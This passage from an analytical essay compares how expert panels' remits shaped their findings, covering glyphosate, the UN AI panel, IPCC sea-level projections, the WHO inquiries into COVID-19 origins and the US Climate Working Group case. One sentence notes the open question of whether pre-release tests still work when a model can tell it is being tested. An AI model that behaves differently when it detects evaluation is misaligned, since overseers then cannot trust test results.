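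Some of the gap arose because EFSA and IARC assessed different things. EFSA left some human studies out of its assessment of genetic damage because the people in them had used products of unknown composition. It acknowledged that some published studies of products had found such damage, and called for further work. It was also concerned about POE-tallowamine, an additive in some products that is more toxic than glyphosate. EFSA's conclusion might well have been less reassuring if the Commission had asked it to assess the products too. But this difference cannot explain their disagreement about pure glyphosate. IARC relied on studies of the pure substance for its verdict on animals, and it rated the evidence of genetic damage as strong for glyphosate alone as well as for the products.

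The evidence rules explain more of the disagreement between EFSA and IARC. EFSA relied on five long-term studies in mice and nine in rats, and IARC did not assess three of each. IARC left out industry results that were public only as summary tables because outsiders could not check them. This rule protected transparency but excluded data. EFSA considered more data, but much of it came from companies that wanted the approval renewed.

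The two groups also disagreed about studies they had both used. In two mouse studies, IARC saw tumours become more common as the dose rose, but EFSA did not accept this as evidence that the chemical causes cancer. Much of the difference comes from the choice of statistical test. Suppose researchers give four groups of 50 mice doses of 0, 1, 2 and 3 units and find 0, 0, 1 and 3 tumours. One test compares the top group with the undosed group. If the chemical did nothing, a difference at least that large would turn up about 12% of the time, so most scientists would not count it as an effect. Another test looks for a trend across all four groups. A trend at least that strong would turn up by chance less than 2% of the time, so most would count it.

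EFSA preferred direct comparisons between groups, partly because researchers had planned these comparisons before starting some of the rat studies. It added that several increases in tumours appeared only at extremely high doses and were within the normal range for untreated animals in the same laboratory. IARC replied to this kind of criticism that the tumours were of types very rare in untreated animals and appeared without other signs of poisoning. Neither body's mandate specified which test to prefer, although the EU's classification rules required EFSA to weigh all the studies together.

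The remits explain most of the difference between IARC and the FAO/WHO meeting, but probably less than half of the difference between IARC and EFSA. The rest is ordinary scientific disagreement, which better-drafted remits would have made easier to see but would not have settled.

### Reassessments and a retraction

Regulators mostly kept their earlier view. In 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found no risks of concern, including for cancer, from glyphosate in food, drinking water or home use, according to National Law Review's *EPA Releases Glyphosate Human Health Open Literature Search Document for Public Comment* (2026). The EU renewed its approval of glyphosate for ten years in 2023.

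In December 2025 a journal retracted a 25-year-old paper that had found glyphosate safe, because Monsanto had ghostwritten it, according to Gorge News Center's *MAHA Pushes Glyphosate Ban as EPA Nears New Safety Review* (2026). The retraction strengthens IARC's case for using only evidence that outsiders can check, though it does not by itself overturn EFSA's conclusion, which rested on many original studies rather than one key paper.

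In late 2026 scientists at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences released several new reviews of the human and animal evidence on whether a common herbicide causes cancer. The journalist Michael Balter, in *Does the most widely used herbicide on the planet cause human cancer?*, writes that all of them point towards a cancer risk, though most had not yet been peer reviewed. He also notes that they draw on previously published studies. If so, the reviews offer a reading of existing evidence more than new findings. Environmental health advocates and some researchers expect them to pressure the EPA to change its position, according to SEJ's *Federal Scientists Flag New Cancer Concerns With Common Herbicide* (2026). In early December, PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) still described researchers as divided.

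The EPA plans to publish a new glyphosate assessment by the end of 2026 that addresses a broader question than before. It will cover commercial products and exposure at work as well as diet, according to National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026). If the EPA reaches a different conclusion this time, readers will need separate answers for the pure substance and for the products to tell whether the change came from the evidence or from the broader question.

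### Who should choose the frame

No one could decide from the data on glyphosate whether to assess the products, whether to trust unpublished company studies or how much weight to give a trend. Erik Millstone and Patrick van Zwanenberg, who study science policy, have argued for years that such choices are partly value judgements, and that governments should make them openly before the scientists start work. These choices are called *risk assessment policy*.

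Millstone (2026) sorts the choices into substantive, procedural and interpretative ones, and argues that officials often pass them off as science. For glyphosate, whether to include products is a substantive choice, because it determines which harms count. Whether to use unpublished studies is a procedural choice, and how much weight to give a trend is an interpretative one.

The rules of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards for the FAO and WHO, define risk assessment policy as documented guidelines for choosing between options where an assessment requires a judgement. Under principles its member states agreed in 2007, the officials who will make the decision should consult the scientists and other interested parties, then set this policy before the assessment begins.

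*Risk-assessment policies*, a study of Codex and five countries, found that in practice governments could not avoid having a risk-assessment policy and could choose only whether to state it. The researchers assumed from the start that some policy judgements always arise, so the finding partly restates their premise. The disagreement between IARC and EFSA is better evidence because it shows the effect of particular choices.

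One objection is that letting a government set the threshold and the evidence rules brings politics into the assessment. A minister who knows that a company can afford 300 tests can set the threshold at 1 in 100 and be fairly confident that the panel will say yes if the tests find no problems. A government could also write an evidence rule that excludes studies it dislikes, and truthfully announce that the experts found nothing.

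The US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often called the Red Book, divided risk assessment into four steps: identifying the hazard, relating dose to response, estimating exposure and characterising the risk. It wanted agencies to keep these steps conceptually distinct from the decision about what to do, so that policy preferences would not influence the findings. It also recognised that assessors must often choose between assumptions that the data cannot settle, and that policy enters into those choices. It recommended written guidelines so that an agency would make them consistently. Millstone (2020) argues that Codex implicitly rejected the Red Book's model, but this makes the Red Book sound more naive about science than it was.

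The Council moved closer to Millstone's position in 1996. *Understanding Risk* argued that a technically sound analysis can still fail if it addresses the wrong problem, and recommended involving the people affected by a decision from the start, including in defining the problem. This answers part of the objection, since a minister would find it harder to choose a convenient threshold if critics took part. But involving more people takes time, and a well-funded lobby can attend more meetings than most citizens can.

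On balance, the case for making these choices openly is stronger. Scientists left to frame the question still make value judgements, but nobody elected them, and the public may have to search a technical annex to find those judgements. A published threshold can still be a bad one, but critics can challenge it before the results arrive.

A charter can't anticipate every reason for leaving out a study, but it can require the panel to explain what difference leaving it out makes. In one of the mouse studies in EFSA's review of glyphosate, malignant lymphoma became more common at the highest dose. Experts discussed the study at length in February 2015, then rejected it in September because a viral infection might have affected the number of tumours. Readers can judge how much the rejection mattered, because EFSA's report records that in February, while the study still counted, the large majority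 of the experts already thought it highly unlikely that glyphosate had caused the tumours.

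## How questions fall outside a remit

EFSA's experts at least recorded the mouse study they rejected. Panels often leave much less of a record when they don't address a question, so readers can't tell whether the experts looked and found nothing or never looked. An *exclusion* is a matter that a panel's charter or working rules prevent it from examining, either formally or in practice. Some charters explicitly forbid certain subjects. Other exclusions result from a rule about evidence, a lack of access, or a belief that another panel is dealing with the matter.

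### Exclusion by subject: military AI

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. Near the end, the panel explained that it had not covered military applications or lethal autonomous weapons, because resolution 79/325 limits its activities to the non-military domain. For the same reason, it placed the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies outside its mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain".

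The sentence the panel quoted from the resolution does not mention chemistry or biology. The panel seems to have reasoned that armies can use chemical and biological weapons, so the military part of that risk must be outside its remit. That would be a fair reading if the sentence were a strict rule, but it is only a recital. The panel could have read it more narrowly, as an instruction not to assess how armed forces use AI, and still have assessed how much AI helps anyone make a pathogen.

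The panel kept one part of the subject, misuse by non-state actors such as terrorist groups, and listed it as an evidence gap. It wrote that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood.

This division is hard to apply to actual evidence. Suppose researchers give half of a group of biology novices an AI model and compare how far each half gets with a difficult laboratory procedure. The result measures what the model adds, whether the person who later misuses it is a terrorist or an army officer, so the experiment is neither military nor civilian. A panel with a non-military limit can still use it, since novices are mostly a civilian worry. But a study of whether AI helps experienced weapons scientists bears mainly on states, because few others employ such people, and a cautious panel would probably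 leave it out. The same study would matter a great deal if one of those scientists acted alone. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory did so in 2001, when he mailed a series of letters containing anthrax.

When drafters define an exclusion by who uses a technology, they also exclude evidence about the technology itself. They may lose sources too, because many of the experts on these weapons work in defence laboratories.

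The panel reasoned differently about hacking. Armed forces attack computer networks too, yet the report discusses at length AI models that find flaws in software, including a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The panel called this a dual-use problem but still covered it, and its account of its mandate has no similar exclusion for military cyber operations. The panel therefore used its judgement to decide how much to exclude, and the resolution would have allowed it to treat biology as it treated hacking. It gave no reason for the difference. Perhaps the evidence on hacking was easier to get and less dangerous to publish.

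The loss from the exclusion is hard to measure, but the UN panel's coverage can be compared with that of the *International AI Safety Report*, a separate assessment that governments started after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN panel. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) devoted a section to biological and chemical risks. They reported that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The UN panel listed the subject once among its evidence gaps and mentioned it a few other times in passing.

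The military limit can't explain all of that brevity. The General Assembly voted on the panel's members only in February 2026, which left them less than five months. They wrote that they had concentrated on some of the most pressing issues.

### Asilomar's narrower agenda

Scientists sometimes impose this kind of limit on themselves. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to work safely with recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of human beings off the agenda. After three and a half days the participants agreed to match laboratory precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, and the US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines the next year. The participants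 would probably have taken longer to agree if they had also debated those two subjects.

Leaving out weapons did little harm to their answer, because they had asked how to stop an organism from escaping by accident, and a sealed laboratory holds it equally well whatever the experimenter intends. In contrast, the UN panel's limit splits a single question about what AI adds to a person's ability to do harm, leaving part of it outside the remit.

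The Asilomar meeting left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans, so others had to take them up. A treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month after the meeting, but it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union was already running a secret programme that later used genetic engineering. National commissions discussed human genetic modification in the 1980s, but scientific academies did not hold an international summit on human gene editing until 2015.

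### Exclusion by evidence rule: the IPCC and the ice sheets

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses published research and does none of its own. Relying on published work keeps most speculation out of its reports but makes them slow to reflect new developments, such as those in the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica in the mid-2000s.

An ice sheet loses ice by melting and by flowing into the sea. Researchers had recently seen some glaciers in Greenland and some ice streams in West Antarctica speed up, but no model yet covered the key processes that could make such changes large and rapid. The IPCC (2007) listed this gap among its main uncertainties, and its summary for policymakers said the published literature gave no basis for including the full effects of changes in ice flow.

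In the chapter behind that summary, the IPCC (2007) projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres between 1980–1999 and 2090–2099, depending partly on emissions. It included the effect of the recent speeding-up of the ice, which it estimated was adding about 0.32 millimetres a year. It assumed that this would continue at the same rate, adding 3.5 centimetres over 110 years. It also calculated the results under two other assumptions. The figures below are for the scenario with the highest emissions.

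| Assumption about the recent speeding-up | Top of the range |
|---|---|
| It fades over about a century | About 0.57 m |
| It continues to add the same amount each year (the published range) | 0.59 m |
| It grows in step with global warming | About 0.76 m |

The published figure was about 2 centimetres too high if the middle assumption was too pessimistic, and about 17 centimetres too low if it was too optimistic in the way the authors considered. Even 0.76 metres was not an upper limit. In slides from a talk, available on the University of Reading's website, Jonathan Gregory, one of the IPCC's authors, repeats the official caveat that larger values "cannot be excluded" and that nobody could give a best estimate. The authors thought they could not assess how likely any of the three assumptions was, but the range that most people saw included only the middle one.

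In the summary's table, the range was labelled as excluding "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", but many readers missed this. RealClimate (2007), a blog run by climate scientists, corrected press reports that the IPCC had cut its highest projection from 88 centimetres to 59, or even to 43. The figure was lower partly because the method had changed. According to the IPCC, its 2001 report would have given similar ranges if it had treated the uncertainties in the same way.

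*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) uses interviews and IPCC documents to explain why the IPCC's 2007 report contained no prediction for the West Antarctic Ice Sheet. In 2001, IPCC scientists had judged that the sheet would be stable until 2100, and had given a very uncertain figure for how fast it could disintegrate in the longer run. New observations then undermined the judgement that the sheet was stable and made the scientists wary of estimating how fast it could disintegrate. As a result, the IPCC told governments less about the danger as the evidence for it grew.

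The evidence rule was only part of the cause. The IPCC authors agreed that the new data mattered most, but O'Reilly and colleagues also found that new writing teams and a new arrangement of chapters had made the uncertainty harder to handle. Other parts of the 2007 assessment suggest that the IPCC could have given an answer under the rule. On climate sensitivity, how much the world warms when carbon dioxide doubles, the authors showed the full spread of plausible values although agreement was limited. The IPCC's working group on impacts also made a judgement about ice, stating with medium confidence that warming of 1 to 4°C would cause at least partial loss of the Greenland ice sheet, and possibly of the West Antarctic one, over centuries to millennia, raising the sea by 4 to 6 metres or more. That question was easier because it did not ask for a figure by 2100.

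There was a respectable scientific reason for caution. Gregory said in Scienceline's *The Iceflow Cometh* that some scientists thought the thinning might be transient and not necessarily a result of global warming. O'Reilly and colleagues accept that the authors may have been right not to force a consensus, but suggest they could have published the range of views and labelled it as disputed. One of the three, Michael Oppenheimer, had criticised the omission in the same Scienceline article, so he was not a neutral observer. But Judith Curry, a climatologist who often accuses the IPCC of overconfidence and agreed with the three on little else, wanted much the same thing. Her *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012) called for a full set of plausible scenarios that included rough estimates.

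In 2013 the IPCC included an estimate for rapid ice flow, and its likely range for sea-level rise by 2100 under the highest-emission scenario was 0.52 to 0.98 metres. A special report in 2019 raised the top of that range to 1.10 metres, mainly because it projected more ice loss from Antarctica. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres for very high emissions, and added in the summary that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out. The reports use different dates, scenarios and methods, so the ice accounts for only part of the increase since 2007. The 2021 format is the more useful precedent, because it let the IPCC report a possibility in which it had low confidence without including it in the likely range.

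### Exclusion by access: the origins of SARS-CoV-2

A charter can include a question without giving the panel the means to answer it. In July 2020 WHO and the Chinese government agreed terms of reference for a joint study of where the virus that causes COVID-19 came from. Under the published terms (WHO, 2020), the approach would be open-minded, "not excluding any hypothesis". One hypothesis people were already debating was an accident at a laboratory in Wuhan, the city where doctors found the first cases.

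The list of studies was less open than that phrase. It included reviews of hospital records and death registers, interviews with early patients, tests of stored blood and frozen sewage, and a map of the animals and goods on sale at the city's Huanan market. It included no review of laboratory records, virus collections or safety procedures. Laboratory workers appear once, among several groups whose stored blood might be worth testing. The terms of reference also described the overall aim as finding the "zoonotic source", meaning an animal source. That wording followed a World Health Assembly resolution and partly presupposed an animal origin. The drafters allowed for "other studies and approaches, as appropriate", so the team could have proposed a laboratory audit. But nothing in the document entitled it to see original data or inspect a site, and China had a say in who joined the team.

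The joint team of 17 Chinese and 17 international experts worked in Wuhan for 28 days in early 2021. It split into three working groups, which covered epidemiology, the genetics of the virus, and animals and the environment (WHO, 2021). No group was assigned to examine laboratories, but the team still rated a laboratory incident when it ranked four possible routes by likelihood. It called spread through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely" and a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". Medical Xpress (2021) reported the laboratory rating, along with complaints that the investigation had lacked access and had not looked at the laboratory theory in enough depth.

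The team did ask about the laboratories. Its leader, the food-safety scientist Peter Ben Embarek, told reporters that Chinese laboratory staff had at first feared a leak, but that nobody could find a similar virus in their records or samples, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2021). This would be strong evidence against a leak if the staff were right, but the team was relying largely on people to report on their own workplace. The United States and 13 allies said the inquiry had lacked the data and samples it needed. Beijing replied that it had given open access to markets, laboratories, patients and data.

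A short calculation shows why access matters so much to a finding like this one. Suppose an expert starts by putting the chance of a laboratory incident at 20%, a number chosen only for illustration. Suppose also that a full search of the records would reveal such an incident nine times out of ten, and would never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance that there was an incident anyway is

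(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.024

or about 2%. Now suppose the panel sees so little that it would catch an incident only one time in ten. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is still about 18%. "We found no trace" is an accurate report in both cases, but only in the first does it justify much confidence. The joint team may have had other grounds for its rating, such as its view that an animal source was likely, but a thin search could not have supplied them.

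The "extremely unlikely" rating may also have been a compromise. Ben Embarek later said that the Chinese team had resisted including the laboratory theory, according to the South China Morning Post's *WHO denies shift on Covid-19 origin probe*. Critics quoted by Health Policy Watch said that the terms of reference let Chinese experts do most of the fieldwork, that the international members never received the raw data, and that both teams had to agree on the final report. Such an agreement rule gives each side a veto, so the Chinese team may have accepted the theory's inclusion only with a rating that low. In a statement quoted by the South China Morning Post (2021), WHO said in August 2021 that addressing the laboratory hypothesis required access to all data.

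WHO then set up a standing panel, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), under a different charter. WHO's *Terms of Reference for the Scientific Advisory Group* (2021) referred to the "source" of the virus and dropped the word "zoonotic". It added biosafety and laboratory security to the expertise that members might have, and provided for minority opinions if the group could not agree. WHO alone appointed the members. These changes made the laboratory question an ordinary part of the remit but did not make it answerable, because the group was to evaluate "all available" findings and had no power to obtain others.

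After more than three years, SAGO reported in June 2025 that it had not had access to original raw data from any source. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) found that the available evidence best supported an animal origin. It found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation of the virus over natural change. The group wrote that it could neither rule out nor prove an accidental laboratory event, and that it could not assess one without more information about the coronavirus work in Wuhan and the conditions there.

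WHO had repeatedly asked China for staff health records and safety documents from the Wuhan laboratories. It had also asked for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients and details of the animals sold in the markets, according to a news release from WHO (2025). The data China withheld therefore hindered work on the animal hypothesis as well as the laboratory one. WHO had also asked Germany and the United States for the material behind unpublished intelligence assessments, but did not get all of it. The group's chair, Marietjie Venter, told Health Policy Watch that the intelligence reports the group did see tended to be speculative.

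Neither group received the laboratory records that would have settled the matter, yet the joint team called a laboratory incident extremely unlikely, while SAGO declined to give a likelihood. Between the two assessments, the evidence for an animal origin had if anything become stronger, with genetic traces of several wild species from the market. The assessments differed mainly in how the experts reported a question they had been unable to investigate. SAGO's version is less satisfying to read, but governments can learn from it which documents are missing and who holds them.

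Three members, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked WHO not to list them as authors, and a fourth resigned two weeks before publication. Twenty-three of the original 27 members repeated in Nature's *COVID's origins* that no one could be certain of the virus's origins until governments provided the requested information or more data appeared.

### Exclusion by division of labour: two reports on AI

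When several panels cover a field, each can drop a subject because it believes another panel is covering it. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* concentrates on "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The broader 2025 edition also addressed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, according to a footnote in the 2026 edition.

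Bengio and colleagues explained the change by saying that careful analysis is especially valuable for frontier risks, where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement other efforts, including the UN panel. But the UN panel had not yet produced anything when they published in February 2026. The team planned the safety report from February to July 2025. If they settled the report's scope in those months, they did so before the General Assembly created the panel, though drafts of the resolution were public by then.

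The UN panel's report came out five months later. It covers the four topics unevenly.

| Topic dropped in 2026 | Where the UN panel takes it up | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Discrimination, unequal outcomes, and the languages and cultures that AI serves badly | In some depth, most of all on language |
| Privacy | Surveillance, mass data collection, and the personal data that AI companions gather | In some depth, mainly as a human right |
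| Environmental impacts | One of the findings on security and systems, and one evidence gap | Names the effects but gives no figures for energy or water use; the panel plans a separate brief |
| Copyright | Two passing mentions | No finding, and no brief announced |

Copyright first appears in the claim that legal clarity about copyrighted training data would help countries attract investment. It appears again in a list of legal frameworks that may have to adapt, among the matters that deserve more study. The panel's plans for further briefs are open-ended and include one on legal and judicial systems, so a later brief could cover copyright, though no one has promised that it will.

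Part of copyright is a matter for courts, and a scientific panel can reasonably leave that part alone. But researchers can measure how often a model reproduces long passages from its training data. This is a contested technical question because the answer affects authors, publishers and AI companies. The UN panel described how language models produce new sentences instead of copying old ones, and elsewhere noted how hard it is to verify whether systems memorise and leak sensitive data, but it did not connect either point to copyright.

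There is still a good case for narrowing. The safety report has just over 30 writers, and its subject changes within months. The space that carbon emissions would have taken went to questions such as whether pre-release tests still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Few other official bodies were assessing those questions for so many governments at once. Bias, privacy and environmental impacts also have their own large research communities. A panel that tries to cover everything can end up with a paragraph on each subject, which is roughly what happened to environmental impacts in the UN panel's report.

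The safety report's section on biological and chemical risks, in turn, covers some of what the UN panel left out when it interpreted the military limit on its remit broadly. But the safety report has no section on military AI either.

The safety report and the UN panel had no agreed list of who covers what, although their shared members should have made coordination easy. Bengio led one effort and co-led the other, and at least two more of the UN panel's members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the safety report. Bengio and colleagues said which topics they were dropping, but they could not oblige the UN panel to take them. The UN panel is chartered to assess opportunities, risks and impacts, but its charter does not name copyright or any of the other three topics. A government official who wants an international expert assessment of AI and copyright would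 do better with the older, January 2025 edition of the safety report.

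## How a remit is enforced, stretched and evaded

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote in a disclaimer to its July report that it had exercised "full discretion" over the contents. Its charter gives nobody the job of checking its reports against its remit, so it was free to read the military limit broadly. Other panels answer to a group of fellow scientists, the governments that commissioned the work, or a judge.

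### Review at the National Academies

The US National Academies negotiate and check a panel's remit before appointing its members. Staff and board members work out the statement of task with the sponsor, along with the cost and length of the study, according to an archived Academies guide. A committee of the governing board must then approve it. The organization picks the experts afterwards, using the statement of task to judge what expertise and perspectives the panel needs.

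Under the National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*, a substantive change to a committee's question partway through its work needs internal approval and the agreement of every sponsor. One sponsor cannot drop an awkward question alone, but the rule does not require the committee's consent.

The Academies also refuse projects that appear to have a foregone conclusion or for which "an evidence base is insufficient", and they avoid projects that would require value judgements. This caution helps to keep the organization trusted, but if these criteria were applied strictly, they would exclude many of the questions Weinberg called trans-scientific.

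Once the committee is satisfied with its draft, outside experts receive the draft and the statement of task together. The committee does not learn which reviewer wrote which comment. The National Academies ask them to check that a consensus report does the following:

- "Respond to all aspects of the Statement of Task but not go beyond it", or beyond the committee's expertise
- support its conclusions and recommendations with evidence, analysis and argument
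- acknowledge uncertainties and gaps in the evidence
- direct any recommendations at specific actors who have the power to carry them out
- acknowledge any conclusion that rests mainly on value judgements or the committee's collective opinion, and give adequate reasons for it
- keep an impartial tone, consider other viewpoints and avoid advocacy
- communicate its main messages clearly, especially in the summary

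Reviewers judge whether the evidence is sound and whether the committee has answered its charge, regardless of their own view of the findings. One or two other experts then decide whether the committee has dealt with the comments properly. Nobody may release the report, even to the sponsor, until these experts and the Academies' review office are satisfied.

Under the first criterion, a committee that quietly skips part of its task should have as much trouble as one that strays outside it. The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of academies, suggests similar questions to its own reviewers. But reviewers who compare a draft with its statement of task will pass a good answer to a badly chosen question. The Oxburgh report would probably have met the first criterion, since the panel answered the narrow question it had been given. Reviewers' comments also stay confidential after publication,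 so outsiders can't find out whether a reviewer objected to an omission.

### Approval by governments at the IPCC

Governments supervise the IPCC directly at the beginning and end of each report. Experts meet to draft an outline, which the member governments negotiate and approve. Several years later, after rounds of review, the governments meet again and go through the summary for policymakers line by line. The authors attend to make sure each change is consistent with the underlying chapters. The governments accept those chapters as a whole, without editing them.

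Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, attributes the IPCC's credibility partly to governments' role in choosing experts and setting scope, combined with the scientists' independence. Line-by-line approval also helps, because a government that has agreed to a sentence will find it awkward to dispute later.

It also gives each government a chance to remove accurate sentences it dislikes. In 2014 Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who co-led the IPCC's chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had deleted almost three-quarters of the text on that subject from the summary. The chapter itself, which few ministers would read, did not change.

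The current dispute is about the deadline. In early 2025, governments meeting in Hangzhou agreed on the outlines of the three main reports in the IPCC's seventh assessment, but not on when to publish them. Some governments wanted the reports in time for the 2028 stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. Others argued that the faster schedule would rush the work and make it harder for developing countries to take part. A meeting in Lima that October also ended without a timetable, and in October 2026 campaigners were warning about the effects of delaying a major IPCC report. The argument about participation is serious, but a government that dislikes a question can get much of what it wants without removing it from the outline, if the answer arrives after the decision.

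### When an option becomes a recommendation

The UN panel has interpreted at least one ambiguity in its own favour, by writing that resolution 79/325 "explicitly" provides for thematic briefs in addition to the annual report. This reading is generous, but it helps the panel respond to events and disadvantages no one.

The panel's treatment of the word "non-prescriptive" is harder to defend. It described its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", yet in its governance chapter it called platforms for dialogue between AI developers, governments and scientists "critical". It judged each of the existing venues it listed, including the AI summits, standards bodies and the network of AI safety institutes, to be "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It then called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for hosting a continuous dialogue that includes every country.

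Advice moves from description to recommendation in small steps. Only the fourth sentence in the table paraphrases the panel, and the others are for comparison.

| Sentence | What a reader has to accept |
|---|---|
| Several forums already host this dialogue | A fact that anyone can check |
| None of them meets continuously with every country present | A finding that anyone can check against the list |
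| A UN platform could meet continuously and include every country | A prediction, which someone who wants a smaller forum can also accept |
| A UN platform is a promising option | That these qualities matter, and that a UN platform is likely to deliver them |
| Governments should set up a UN platform | That it is worth the cost and better than the alternatives |

A panel can defend the third sentence as non-prescriptive because it states what an option would achieve and leaves readers to decide whether they want it, but the fourth also expresses approval. Elsewhere in the same chapter, the panel wrote that closing the digital divide "will require new mechanisms". This also sounds like advice, but it at least states the goal the mechanisms would serve.

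The panel had some basis for its preference, since it named the qualities it wanted and described how the existing venues fell short. But it didn't ask whether enlarging one of those venues would work as well, and it cited no research in the passage, although its task under its charter is to synthesise existing research. It also listed the real-world effectiveness of governance instruments among its evidence gaps. Readers may also notice that a UN-created panel was praising a UN solution. Still, this is a small stretch of the remit, because the wording is mild and the panel presented the platform as a complement to the other venues.

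The panel was stricter about a more contentious proposal. At the launch, an Al Jazeera journalist asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine AI models before their release. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role, and later in the briefing said that doing so would politicise its work and damage its ability to provide evidence. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, described the job a little more broadly, as giving governments the evidence and the options, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. Both positions are reasonable, but a panel that endorses a forum and declines to comment on a testing body has still favoured the forum, and a hasty reader could take its silence as a verdict on the testing body. The panel would be more consistent if it set out the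 likely effects of both.

### The Climate Working Group

Under US law, officials can't reclassify a group's advice as information by telling the group not to make recommendations. The US Department of Energy lost a case on this point over a panel that had no charter.

The subject was the endangerment finding, a 2009 determination by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. It was the legal basis for US rules on greenhouse gas emissions. In spring 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, personally invited five researchers to review the science: John Christy, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick, Roy Spencer and Judith Curry, the climatologist who had called for wider scenarios of sea-level rise. All five question mainstream climate science or policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated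 federal law, judge rules* (2026). The Energy Department called them the Climate Working Group, and they met in secret at least 18 times.

The group received its remit by e-mail. On 14 April a political appointee at the department sent the members the passages of the Clean Air Act under which the EPA had made its finding, to help them target their work. Five days later an official told them that their "exact charge" was to provide an update on the science relevant to the finding. On 24 April the appointee promised to pass on a new deadline from the EPA, and wrote that the agency would wait for the group's work and include it in the rulemaking. The Environmental Defense Fund quotes these messages in *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026). The fund is a campaign group that sued over the affair, so it had reason to pick the most damaging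 lines, but it has since put more than 100,000 pages of the records online.

The members accepted on condition that no official would edit their text, and they reported that none had. They were still less independent than this suggests, because Wright had chosen the members and his officials had chosen the question.

The final report, dated 23 July 2025, went well beyond updating the science. The group argued that warming from carbon dioxide might do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that aggressive policies to limit it could do more harm than good. A National Academies reviewer would have had to ask whether the second claim was within the charge. This group had no public charge to check the claim against, and the department provided the comments on the draft.

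The EPA published its proposal to repeal the finding the same month. The Environmental Defense Fund counted 22 citations of the group in the proposal. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset*, the proposal's scientific argument relied heavily on the group's draft of 27 May. More than 85 climate researchers responded with a 459-page rebuttal. Kristie Ebi, an epidemiologist whose work the group had cited, said in Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report* that the group was right that some crops grow faster in air rich in carbon dioxide. But she said it had ignored her findings that wheat and rice grown in such air contain less protein and fewer vitamins.

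### The exemption for exchanging information

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued on 12 August 2025. They argued that the group was an advisory committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so it should have had a balanced membership and met in public. On 4 September the government told the court that it had disbanded the group and that the case was therefore moot. Members were still saying publicly that they were at work, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Secret Group That Wrote "Climate Science Report" is Not Exempt* (2025).

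The government's main defence was that the regulations exempted any group "assembled to exchange facts or information with a Federal official". The exemption is sensible, because without it an official who invited a few experts to talk might first have to file a charter. The department said that its staff's comments on the draft, and some changes the group made in response, were such an exchange.

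Judge William Young rejected this defence on 17 September in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* (Young 2025). He compared the group with those in earlier cases. In one, the White House had invited different people every two weeks to exchange views with officials. The conversation was the purpose of those meetings, and the participants never wrote a report. Wright's group had a fixed membership and a document to produce. Young considered one round of comments on an otherwise independent report incidental to that work. The members had insisted on their independence as a mark of quality, and this insistence therefore counted against the exemption.

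A second precedent, *Heartwood v. U.S. Forest Service*, concerned a committee that drafted an ecological assessment. The agency had expressly asked it not to make recommendations, and the published assessment carried a statement that it contained none. The court held that the Act still covered the committee because the agency wanted the assessment to inform its policy.

Young also looked at the conclusion of the climate group's report. In it, the group called for weighing the risks and benefits of a changing climate against the costs of acting, and wrote that an approach that acknowledges the benefits of carbon dioxide is "essential" for good decisions. Young found that no reasonable jury could see this as anything other than advice, and that calling the report a mere review of the literature "borders on sophistry".

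By that standard, the UN panel's "promising option" would probably count as advice too. This doesn't mean the panel broke its charter, since advice can fall short of prescribing a policy. American courts use a low threshold because they are deciding whether a group must work in the open. A panel told to be non-prescriptive would find it hard to write anything useful under that threshold.

### Why the report could still be cited

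The plaintiffs had also asked the court to stop the government from using the report, but it did not do so. In September Young denied them an immediate order because he saw no irreparable harm. They wanted the group's records before the EPA stopped taking comments on 22 September, but he reasoned that they could challenge the final rule later if it relied on the report.

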